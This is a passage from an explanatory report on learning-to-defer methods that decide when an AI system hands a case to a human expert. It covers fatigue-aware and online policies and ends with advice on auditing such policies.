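| Everything, slightly | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.17 | 5.18 |
| Everything, moderately | 5.84 | 5.71 | 5.41 | 5.25 |
| Everything, heavily | 5.89 | 5.75 | 5.48 | 4.83 |

With heavy alterations, switching reduced the cost by 18% compared with ordinary deferral. When only the numbers changed, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The middle columns support the argument for switching, because ordinary deferral was better than deferring unfamiliar cases when the changes were limited but worse when they were large, and an office doesn't know in advance which kind of change it will face.

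The test favoured these methods in some ways. Random alterations produce cases that look odd, and under heavy alteration the second method recognised nearly all of them. A fraudster who copies an ordinary customer's details would not look odd, so novelty detection would miss the fraud for the same reason it misses Meehl's broken leg. The experts were also simulated, so their advantage on altered cases came from a formula. Real investigators might do no better than the software on a nonsensical application.

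### Policies that learn as they go

A policy can track how well the human and the AI are doing instead of detecting strange cases. Mou and colleagues gave the rejector a memory of the expert's recent results, so that it could send fewer cases to an expert who was tiring. With simulated experts based on the accuracy curves of three real picture labellers, overall accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points higher than with a policy that ignored time. The gains were similar with the labellers' actual answers, but there were only 200 answers from each labeller, so the smallest gain could have been due to chance.

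Most of the benefit came from what the model had learned from the training data about when the expert usually tired, rather than from live tracking. When Mou and colleagues withheld all feedback about the expert's results, accuracy fell by no more than 0.36 points. An office might get much of the same gain from a written rule that sends people fewer cases late in a shift. Live feedback helped more when the expert departed from their usual pattern.

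A similar test on chest X-rays also favoured the new method, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make differences between methods easier to see. They warn that an employer could use records of a person's accuracy over time to monitor that person, and advise using the records only for deferral decisions.

Other methods learn from each new case, without a separate training period. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* assumes that the system finds out only whether the answer it chose was right, which is the strictest form of the hidden-evidence problem. The method therefore makes some choices at random. In its theoretical version, the share of random choices falls from 10% at the thousandth case to 1% at the millionth. In a test with three simulated experts whose specialities shifted between news topics, the experts it consulted were usually right about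 the articles it gave them.

The method's average loss is guaranteed to approach that of the best single policy in hindsight. But the guarantee improves slowly, with the bound on the average excess loss falling to a tenth when the number of cases rises a thousandfold. And if people decide better than the system in the first half of the year and worse in the second, even the best single policy may not be very good, unless the inputs signal the change.

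Random choices are also a problem in themselves. With four topics and three experts, the system sometimes picks one of the seven options at random, so it may issue a topic without any evidence that it is right. That does little harm with news articles, but a hospital couldn't do it with diagnoses. Having people answer a random sample of cases, without acting on their answers, yields the same kind of information but takes some staff time.

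The system may also be able to learn about people it hasn't consulted. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, treat experts' errors as partly shared, so a result from one expert changes the estimates for the others. If one forecaster suddenly starts underestimating demand, a sales office might suspect that the market has changed and that its other forecasters' estimates are too low as well. This works only to the extent that people's errors move together, so the inference would be misleading if that forecaster were simply tired.

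A policy that keeps learning in effect changes every day, which makes it harder to audit than a fixed one. The office should save a dated copy at regular intervals so that it can reconstruct why the policy did or didn't defer a case. A week of faulty outcome data could also teach the system to stop consulting the office's best people. To guard against this, the office can limit how much the share of deferred cases may change in a week without approval, and keep a fixed policy to fall back on.
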